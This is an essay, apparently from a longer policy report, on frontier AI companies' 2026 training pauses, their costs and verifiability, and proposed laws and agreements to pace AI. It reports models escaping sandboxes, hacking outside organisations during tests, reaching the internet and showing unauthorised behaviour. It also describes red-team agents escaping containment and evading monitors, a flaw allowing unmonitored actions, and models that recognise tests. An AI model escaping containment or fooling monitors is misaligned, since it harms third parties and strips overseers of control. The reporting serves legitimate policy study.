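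Critics objected mostly to the broken promise. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one reader recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Another said that people had chosen jobs because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, and that his own earlier writing had discussed escape clauses. Both sides have a point, since the published policy included an escape clause, but Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment.

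Another commenter was surprised that hardly anyone had mentioned money, since Amodei and Karnofsky both stood to become very rich when Anthropic listed its shares. Their financial interest is a good reason to want outsiders to check the company's argument, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive about it. They feared that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own promises. They also thought a real pause would have been a more credible warning than a written report. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They added that Anthropic, by its own logic, should be campaigning harder for regulation.

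Anthropic softened its position slightly on 2 April by adding that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the two situations. It described the change as mostly a clarification. The sentence, which was still in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* in July, allows the company to slow down alone but doesn't oblige it to.

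## What happened when AI companies slowed down in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their most advanced work in 2026, for periods ranging from 11 days to at least six weeks. So far, neither company shows obvious signs of having lost much. These pauses are the first real evidence on premise 6, that slowing down is feasible. But they were short, the companies set their own terms, and most of the pauses followed an accident.

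| Company and dates | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Outside check | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks, and its largest planned run | Safety work, with extra resources | The July attack on Hugging Face | None announced | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside hacking tests, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Other training | Apparently, break-ins by its models during tests | None announced | No exact date given |
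| Meta, by mid-September | Release of a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | None announced | Unclear |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Tests of its defences by AI agents | A research model reached the internet | None announced | Training resumed after 11 days |
| OpenAI, from 28 September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | None announced | OpenAI shelved the release |
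| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller research, sales of existing models | None, according to Amodei | METR staff inside the company might see it | Due to end in January unless extended |

### Stopping after an accident

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software safely. Axios described a narrower, two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August.

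Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it had also paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" and reassigned the engineers to secure its systems using AI models, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 test runs and found accidents in which Claude had hacked three organisations, KTVU reports. In its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted hacking tests by outside groups and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a set of simulated tasks in which a model practises, so a company can pause the riskier ones and keep training with the rest.

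Meta and Google had similar accidents. On 5 August, Meta said that a faulty setup during outside security testing had let its Muse AI onto the internet, where it hacked another company. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. On 18 September, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Google did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked about the hacks, and it does not appear to have announced a pause.

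An accident is therefore not enough to make a company stop, at least publicly. Google might have paused some work in May without telling anyone. The public list of pauses depends on what companies choose to reveal, so it may leave out short pauses and accidents that didn't lead to a pause.

### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's second pause covered much more of its work than the first. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and barred its staff from using them for tasks with tools such as a web browser. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

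OpenAI used the time to test its own defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some succeeded. They found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services, which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, though this does not rule out routes that take more effort.

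One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. An attacker could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems, including some popular web software. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They released one after OpenAI told them about the problem.

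This is good evidence for premise 2, that time lets safety practice catch up, at least in security. OpenAI found real faults in less than two weeks, and one of the repairs helped people outside AI. The work also suited AI agents, because anyone can check whether an agent has escaped. An 11-day pause would probably do much less for alignment, where a correct answer is harder to recognise.

The pause may also have been longer or shorter than the repairs required. OpenAI itself decided when its defences were good enough. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year, which had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the vulnerabilities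 that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### A model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its researchers raised safety concerns. It said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The halt is a stronger sign of restraint than a brief pause in training, because OpenAI gave up the chance to sell a nearly finished product on schedule.

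But withholding a release does not necessarily slow development. If staff could still use the model for research, it could have helped them build its successor. OpenAI resumed internal use of its frontier models three days after news of the halted rollout, though it did not say whether these included GPT-6.1 Astra. A few weeks later, Zvi Mowshowitz was already writing about the expected arrival of version 6.2.

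### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

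Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes the work that Anthropic is doing in the meantime.

- It had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders.
- It has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, so that hackers will find it harder to steal the model weights, the files that determine how a model works.
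- It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and is replacing some outside software with its own, partly with Claude's help.
- It is improving the data and training environments that shape a model's behaviour, and checks whether major new training methods are safe and easy to monitor before adopting them.

It is hard to judge how alarming the number of security issues is without knowing their severity. Amodei said the number was representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry. If so, other companies may have thousands of similar issues and may not have stopped to fix them.

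The 100 extra staff are about 2% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. That understates the change, since many employees work in sales or administration and cannot train a model. Moving senior people also has a larger effect than moving others, because a new training run would need them most.

Smaller-scale research continues. Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that this will recover some of the lost time, though by no means all, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Researchers can try new methods on small models in December and use the best in the large run in January. The next model may then be better than the one Anthropic would have started in November, which could make up for part of the delay.

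Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research aimed at making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei sees the rule as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Safety researchers can apparently use the new model immediately, which would give their work a short head start.

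The 14-day wait is very short. Amodei has called a wait of 60 to 90 days a promising proposal, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days, and each one makes its research 20% faster than the last. If its researchers must wait 14 days before using each new model, the company does about 2% less research over those 120 days than it would with no wait. With a 90-day wait, it does 12.5% less. The 14-day rule is useful mainly for learning whether such a wait works, since a company must decide which models count as advancing the frontier and stop its researchers from using them early.

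### What Anthropic had told investors

Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next model in November, five weeks after filing its share prospectus on 26 October. That decision looks more cautious than the prospectus. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that pacing the frontier was "not something they will do on their own". In his reading, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators, but any other measure had to apply to the whole industry. He also thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

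The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A six-week delay is far less than the industry-wide pacing Amodei wants, and the company could still refuse to make a longer one by itself. A prospectus is also a poor guide to what managers intend to do, because companies write it partly to protect themselves from lawsuits and so list almost everything that could go wrong. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, noted that long lists of risks are common, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

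Anthropic's investor filing is a better guide to what the company thinks could hurt its business. Anthropic told investors that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of less cautious rivals, according to the filing as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This agrees with Amodei, who wrote in November that the six-week delay was substantial.

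Anthropic also warned that its models might develop so quickly that the company could not put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The warning restates premise 1 in legal language, but it presents the speed of development as an external risk. The November delay showed that Anthropic controls at least some of that speed. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

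Anthropic's legal structure gives it some freedom to slow down. The company explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose most of the board. Shareholders who disliked a delay would find it hard to reverse. But they could sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money or reward its staff.

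### What did the pauses cost?

In November OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure. In the same statement, it proposed limits on how capable AI should become. OpenAI had a reason to emphasise the competitive disadvantage, because it was arguing that cautious developers need shared standards to protect them from less cautious ones. That argument would have been weaker if the pause had not set the company back.

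Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may still have put OpenAI at a disadvantage. During those 11 days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, initially with restricted access. Mowshowitz later judged Opus 5.5 clearly the best model on offer. He guessed that Argon was probably no match for it, based on the lack of excitement while people were still evaluating Argon. OpenAI's customers had to choose between an older OpenAI model and a newer one from Anthropic.

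A frontier model takes months to prepare, so neither rival can have built its model in response to the pause, and OpenAI would have faced both launches anyway. The pause could have set back its work on later models by 11 days. Shelving the release probably hurt it more, because it had nothing new to sell that autumn. No published figures separate the effects of the pause from those of the shelved release.

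The pause may also have eased OpenAI's shortage of computing power. In early September, demand for its Astra model left it so short that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) treated this and the company's talk of a safety slowdown as a "double-pause". Any chips that OpenAI took off training could have served customers instead. That would lower the financial cost of a pause, but it would not make the safety reasons false, and the September accident came more than a week after the report.

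The delay could leave Anthropic's revenue roughly 16% lower at any later time than it would otherwise have been, or $2.7 billion lower in a quarter the size of the third quarter of 2026. Revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second. The estimate assumes that revenue keeps growing at that rate, that new models drive all the growth, and that the delay pushes everything back by six weeks. The true figure could be much lower, because existing models would still attract customers and smaller-scale research will recover some of the time. It could also be higher if customers moved to a rival and stayed there.

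Idle chips could add to the cost of the delay. Anthropic has agreed to pay roughly $450 billion for computing over the next seven to ten years, much of it whether it uses the chips or not. That averages $5 billion to $7 billion every six weeks. But only some of the chips would have been training the new model, and Anthropic can use those for customers or safety work. It can also afford this delay, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and later raised another $81 billion by selling shares.

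Its position relative to rivals is harder to measure. Amodei said that only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and about an eighth of a 12-month lead. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. Six weeks would be about a third of that lead.

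Amodei also claims more broadly that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission. Outsiders cannot easily test this, because nobody knows what a company would have sold if it had released a model earlier. He also believes the benefits of restraint can offset what a company gives up. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few people have done this.

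Anthropic's delay is a good test of that theory, and it is too early to know the result. OpenAI published its statement a few hours after Amodei's essay but did not announce a delay.

### The share price went up

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay and closed at $106.45. This is evidence against the view that investors treat every delay as a disaster.

The share price doesn't show that investors like slowdowns, though, because a newly listed company's shares can easily move by 15% for reasons unrelated to its latest announcement. Anthropic had sold the shares at $83. They rose by more than a third on the first day, fell to $73.85 on 25 November, and then gained about 24% in the days before Amodei announced the delay in his essay, closing at $91.88.

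Even if the delay caused part of the rise, it is unclear why. Investors may have thought that better security made an expensive accident less likely, that six weeks was too short to matter, or that the essay was good publicity. The effect on sales will not appear until the delayed model would have been ready, well into 2027 if its training and testing take several months. A better measure of the cost would be whether Anthropic loses customers then.

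### Can outsiders check any of this?

A sceptic can accept every fact in Anthropic's announcement and still doubt that the company gave anything up. Nobody outside Anthropic knew that pretraining was due to start in November until Amodei announced the delay. A company whose chips arrived late, or whose data was not ready, could call the wait a safety delay and lose nothing. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but the public has only Anthropic's word for the original date.

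The end date is no easier to check. Anthropic will start pretraining when it is satisfied with its own progress, by whatever standard it chooses. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks someone who relied on its public statements might have thought that its most capable models were still on hold.

Anthropic had already changed conditions it set for itself before February, when it withdrew its promise to pause. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, but it had not published the fourth level in the promised detail, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The company later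 said its current policy set out which abilities would require the fourth level. Obsolete answered that the detailed tests for warning signs were still missing.

There are some reasons to doubt the sceptics. Anthropic's shares were already trading when it announced the delay, and a listed company that misleads investors about its most important product risks expensive lawsuits. More than 100 people are changing jobs inside the company, and some of them would probably notice if the official reason were false. The METR staff with employee-like access may also be able to see the training schedule, although Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's earlier report.

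Outsiders can also check some of what a pause produces. For example, Brotli's developers released updated versions and published a record of the flaw that OpenAI had found. This confirms that OpenAI was testing its own defences, though it could have done so without stopping any training.

These replies make an outright lie unlikely. They are less reassuring about vague promises, which a company can keep while doing very little. Someone with inside access could check "at least six weeks," but they could check "a higher standard of safety" only if Anthropic publishes the standard before deciding whether it has met it.

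### Did the staff get any rest?

None of the companies appears to have reported how its pause affected working hours, sick leave or burnout. This is a serious gap in the evidence for the argument that slowing down relieves exhausted researchers, since the 2026 pauses were the first chance to test it.

The companies' statements suggest that many people changed tasks and few had less to do. Brockman called OpenAI's effort a security sprint, which implies intense work. OpenAI's security staff had to understand and repair the flaws that its agents found before training could resume, and every extra day kept its most capable models idle. These staff may well have worked longer hours during the pause than before it.

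Anthropic has moved people from training teams to safety teams, which should help by spreading the extra work among more staff. Its delay is long enough for some of the new arrivals to become useful, but they also need somebody to teach them. If 150 people shared the 18,000 security fixes, the work would take three ordinary working weeks at an hour per fix, or 12 weeks at four hours per fix. AI tools probably did much of this work, and Anthropic has not published how many hours its staff spent on it.

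The companies could easily answer the question by comparing average hours, weekend work and sick leave in the month before a pause with the same figures during it, for both the training and the safety teams. They could publish those figures without revealing anything about how to build a model.

### From six weeks to a year

Short pauses show that a frontier company can stop a large piece of work, move people to safety projects and start again. They also show that it may find serious faults when it looks for them. Before August 2026, people could reasonably doubt that OpenAI would stop training at all while its rivals continued.

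But a longer slowdown would hurt a company in ways that a short one would not. A company with a three-month lead can stop for six weeks and still be ahead. If it stops for six months, it ends up three months behind, and it may lose customers and researchers who would have stayed through a shorter delay. In the quarter before Anthropic filed its prospectus, more than 80% of its revenue came from models less than six months old. This suggests that a company without a new model for a year would be in a very different position from one that was six weeks late. It doesn't prove that customers would leave if nothing new came out, because they may simply move to whatever is newest.

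Debt and fixed costs also become more dangerous the longer a slowdown lasts. Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, but many of its computing costs are fixed. The company warned that slower growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default on its loans, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A six-week slowdown is unlikely to cause that, but a year-long one might, particularly if rivals kept cutting their prices.

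The benefits of a pause may also grow unevenly. Security teams find the easiest faults first, so the second month could produce fewer repairs than the first. Alignment research might instead show little until researchers had worked for many months. The pauses of 2026 were long enough to test the benefits for security work but much too short to test them for alignment research.

They also did little to slow the overall pace. Suppose Anthropic made no progress for six weeks, then spent the rest of the year at the doubled speed that METR estimated. It would still make as much progress in 12 months as it would have in about 21 months at the old speed.

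## What would make a slowdown hold?

A slowdown would be most likely to hold if the law bound every frontier company in a country, outsiders could see what each company was training, and the United States and China accepted similar limits. As of December 2026, none of these conditions is met. The companies that paused work in 2026 set their own terms.

A company has a reason to break a joint limit when the gain is worth more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose three months of secret training would be worth $3 billion. With a 30% chance of getting caught, only a penalty above $10 billion would deter the company. If inspectors raise the chance to 90%, about $3.3 billion is enough. Governments rarely fine companies $10 billion, so good inspection matters a great deal.

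| Route | Who must agree | How others could notice cheating | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter from staff | The signatories, then a government | There is nothing to cheat on | Nobody promises to slow down |
| Conditional pledge | Enough researchers at every leading lab | Colleagues see who is still working | Staff at one lab can block it |
| Agreement between companies | Every leading company | Outside evaluators work inside each one | Antitrust law, and no penalty |
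| National law | A legislature | Audits, evaluators and whistleblowers | The tests and thresholds are unfinished |
| International agreement | At least the United States and China | Inspectors track chips and check their use | Secret research |
| Limits on working hours | Legislatures | Time records and complaints | Exemptions and unrecorded work |

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter from AI company employees, had 1,134 signatories when it came out on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). Willison notes that the number later reached 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

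The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They thought society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the missing tools.

The open letter from frontier lab employees asked for much less than the 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that the signatories wanted governments to prepare for coordination, not to change the pace of development now. The smaller request probably helps explain why so many people inside the industry signed. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter, so their employees took little risk by signing.

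The letter may still make a joint slowdown easier. In the game where a company should slow only if it is two-thirds confident that its rival will too, public evidence that the rival's staff are worried could raise that confidence. But signing a request to Washington is weak evidence of how someone would act if slowing down threatened their job or shares.

The US government had already held back some models by then. Fortune reports that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials found it had abilities like those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic. So officials can delay a release, but controlling who may use a finished model does not stop a company from training the next one.

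### A promise to stop if others do

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race* (2026), a proposal posted online in May, would ask researchers for a much bigger commitment. Each would promise to stop capability work for at least *K* months, but only if at least *N* employees of every frontier lab made the same promise, so nobody would have to stop alone. Crowdfunding works similarly when backers pay only if a project reaches its target.

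Researchers would sign with their real names and prove where they worked. A website would show how many people had signed at each lab, without identifying the labs, and the organisers would publish the researchers' names only once the condition was met. Signatories could then take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to work on anything but safety.

The proposal names seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Requiring enough signatures at every one would let the staff of any lab block the plan. If each lab had an independent 80% chance of reaching *N*, the chance that all seven would reach it is only 21%. Requiring only five of the seven would raise the chance of success to 85%, but then two labs might carry on while the others lost staff. One commenter estimated that the less trustworthy labs were two to five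 months behind the leader, so a year-long halt would need people from xAI as well.

People could also lose their jobs for signing. Researchers on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor, and Chinese researchers might face further consequences. The proposal gives no way to check a signer's work email address without some risk that the employer finds out.

Once researchers had publicly signed a pledge to stop training models, their colleagues would soon notice anyone who continued. It would be harder to tell whether someone had broken the pledge by moving to a safety project that also made the models more capable. Their employer might also replace some of the missing labour with AI, so a walkout would probably have less effect each year.

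The idea comes partly from biologists who agreed to stop working towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Slowing AI would be much harder, because researchers would be interrupting the main business of some of the world's most valuable companies, while the biologists gave up a promising line of research.

The pledge would give some tired researchers several months off, but it would not relieve the safety staff who kept working. Nobody appears to have launched it yet.

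### Agreements between companies

Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down. In September, according to The Indian Express, Amodei argued that they should voluntarily set common standards while lawmakers caught up. They might agree, for example, on a minimum testing time for each model or on how quickly to increase the size of training runs.

Amodei wanted outside evaluators with employee-like access to check whether each company kept its promises. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to admit them. But Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. An evaluator can confirm that a company ran a safety test without seeing everything it is training. To verify a speed limit, the evaluator would need to know about every large training run, which is information a rival would want.

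Antitrust law is another obstacle. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If two competitors agree to delay their products, customers have less to choose from, whatever the companies' motives. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Good intentions don't automatically make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. Their professional society argued that price competition would encourage shoddy, dangerous work. The court rejected this defence because Congress had decided that competition was good for the public.

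There is also reason to be suspicious when companies slow down together. In 1969 the US government accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies could likewise agree to delay expensive safeguards and call this responsible pacing.

The antitrust risk depends on what companies agree to do. Sharing accident reports or using the same safety tests restricts competition much less than jointly setting release dates. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and Congress could pass an exemption that applied only to safety. The simplest solution would be for the government to impose the limit, so that competitors would not have to agree on one.

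A legal agreement could still fail if one large company refused to join or pulled out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November, just before Anthropic announced its delay. Google had broken no promise, but its releases show how quickly customers could find an alternative to a company that slowed down.

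### What could a law require?

By November, Amodei wanted compulsory rules for frontier companies, like those for aircraft and medicines. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports that he thought a single company ignoring a voluntary standard could endanger the public. He set out five principles for legislation in his second essay on pacing.

- **Risk assessment:** Companies would assess the dangers of a new frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would also report serious incidents.
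- **Testing and auditing:** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as helping people make biological weapons or escaping human control. Regulators could block unacceptable training, internal use or releases.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier company would have to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement:** A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
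- **Pacing:** Regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless their safeguards had improved to match.

According to UA.News, the law could instead limit how much computing power companies use to make models more capable, but Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability. He would let an expert agency set them and doesn't propose specific ones himself.

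Anthropic had described some of the mechanisms in June. Under that plan, The Decoder reports, companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Independent evaluators would have no financial ties to the companies they examined, and a rating and assignment system would keep companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Whistleblower protection would also help, because an employee might see a forbidden training run long before an auditor did.

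Companies could still evade badly written rules. If the waiting period applied only when a new model was at least 10% more capable than the one before, a company could make four improvements of 9% each and end up with a model 41% more capable without waiting. To prevent this, regulators could compare each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period.

Risk reports may also be easy to manipulate. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He says Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law while treating another as its real policy.

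Much of what a law would need does not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this problem in a proposal by OpenAI, which gave far more detail on how federal rules would override state laws than on how anyone would measure models, set thresholds or organise the assessors. Congress can order an agency to test for loss of control, but the agency can't do it reliably until researchers know how.

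Some of the difficulty comes from regulating individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a threshold based on computing power can soon become outdated, and that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model. They would instead regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful systems. Amodei's rules for frontier companies partly follow this approach, but his waiting period still requires somebody to decide when one model is much more capable than another.

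### OpenAI's capability limits

OpenAI proposed its own limits a few hours after Amodei's essay, in *People must remain in control of the future*. It wrote that society should limit how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities, and that the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. To pass each threshold, a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, starting with evidence that people could monitor what the model was doing.

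OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model assigns the correct probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually appear, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

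Companies can get different perplexities for equally good predictions. Suppose two models give the same ten-word sentence a total probability of 1 in 8¹⁰. If one model splits the sentence into ten tokens and the other splits it into 15, their perplexities per token are 8 and 4. A regulator would therefore have to require every company to use the same text and the same method of calculation.

Pachocki accepts that the figures are hard to compare between labs. According to TechCrunch, he also said that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could stay under a limit and still make its system much more useful by giving it better tools or more time to reason. Limits might also give companies a reason to make their models look less capable than they are. OpenAI calls for other evaluations alongside perplexity, but models that recognise tests could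 make those results unreliable too.

In its statement, OpenAI names no enforcer or penalty. But in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, had asked Congress in September for mandatory national safety rules based on capability. Without such a law, OpenAI's limits would be voluntary, and a rival could ignore them.

### Would Congress go further?

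Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. The bill would avoid some arguments about how long to delay each model, but a court would need a workable definition of AI that surpasses human intellect, and a domestic law would not bind developers abroad.

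Others doubt that case-by-case approval can work. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators don't know how to predict a model's dangers reliably, and fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says Amodei's proposals would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically. These are strong objections to relying on the tests alone, but weaker ones to compulsory evaluators and incident reports, which could help outsiders discover that the tests were failing.

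Anthropic's lobbying is another reason for doubt. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says the only federal bill Anthropic had backed was an October draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm. UA.News reports that a leading Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise the draft after it leaked. Amodei now wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and says passing his proposals will be one of his top priorities. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so observers should soon be able to compare what the company supports with what Amodei wrote.

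### Could the United States and China agree?

The United States and China have only taken first steps. In September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline does not limit what either country trains, but it could help after an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, because one government could explain to the other that it had not ordered the attack.

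A much more ambitious draft agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the number of basic arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in a training run and ban research that would advance AI dangerously. People could keep using today's safe applications.

Because the governments don't trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners were using them for. Frontier training needs large numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, which makes tracking more practical. An inspector could compare manufacturers' sales with the chips in registered data centres and investigate any that were missing.

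The agreement has to restrict research as well as training runs, because better methods let a run of the same size achieve more. If they halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability each year, then after three years a run at the legal limit would achieve what once took eight times as much computing power. But research is much harder to inspect than training runs. A few people can develop a better method on a small number of chips, and a government that wanted to cheat could keep their work secret.

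The AI Futures Project's plan is to pause first and negotiate during the pause. This would give negotiators more time before the technology changed again, but the first country to pause would have to trust that the talks would succeed, unless other countries paused on the same day.

Amodei has raised the idea of a global pause while governments negotiate, but he considers an agreement on it unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* (2026). He wants talks with China while the United States keeps restricting China's access to chips. The two policies partly conflict, because China may see an offer to slow down together as an attempt to keep it behind. But Washington could also offer to relax some of the restrictions in exchange for inspections, although that would reduce the American lead if the agreement later collapsed.

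### Limits on working hours

Governments could protect researchers by limiting their working hours rather than the models they build. Unlike a cap set by one employer, a legal limit would also apply to that employer's domestic rivals.

The European Union limits the working week to an average of 48 hours, including overtime, but lets member countries allow individual employees to opt out. Countries can also exempt managers and others who decide their own hours. Britain, home to Google DeepMind and AISI, kept similar rules after leaving the EU. Many senior AI researchers could probably claim an exemption or might feel pressure to sign an opt-out.

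The average also allows long hours before a launch. British employers normally calculate it over 17 weeks, which allows 816 hours in total. A tester could work 72 hours a week for six weeks if they averaged about 35 hours for the other 11. This would at least guarantee some recovery, which many people at the American labs don't get.

Governments have not always enforced limits on working hours. In 2015 the EU's highest court ruled that Greece had failed to apply the 48-hour limit to hospital doctors. Similarly, American trainee paediatricians' hours barely changed after new limits came in.

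China's experience with the "996" schedule is more relevant to technology companies. Chinese law generally sets a 40-hour week and limits overtime to 36 hours a month, for a total of about 48 hours a week. In August 2021 the Supreme People's Court and the labour ministry published ten model cases to guide courts and arbitrators. In one, a delivery company had dismissed a worker who refused to work 996, and arbitrators awarded him 8,000 yuan, then about $1,200.

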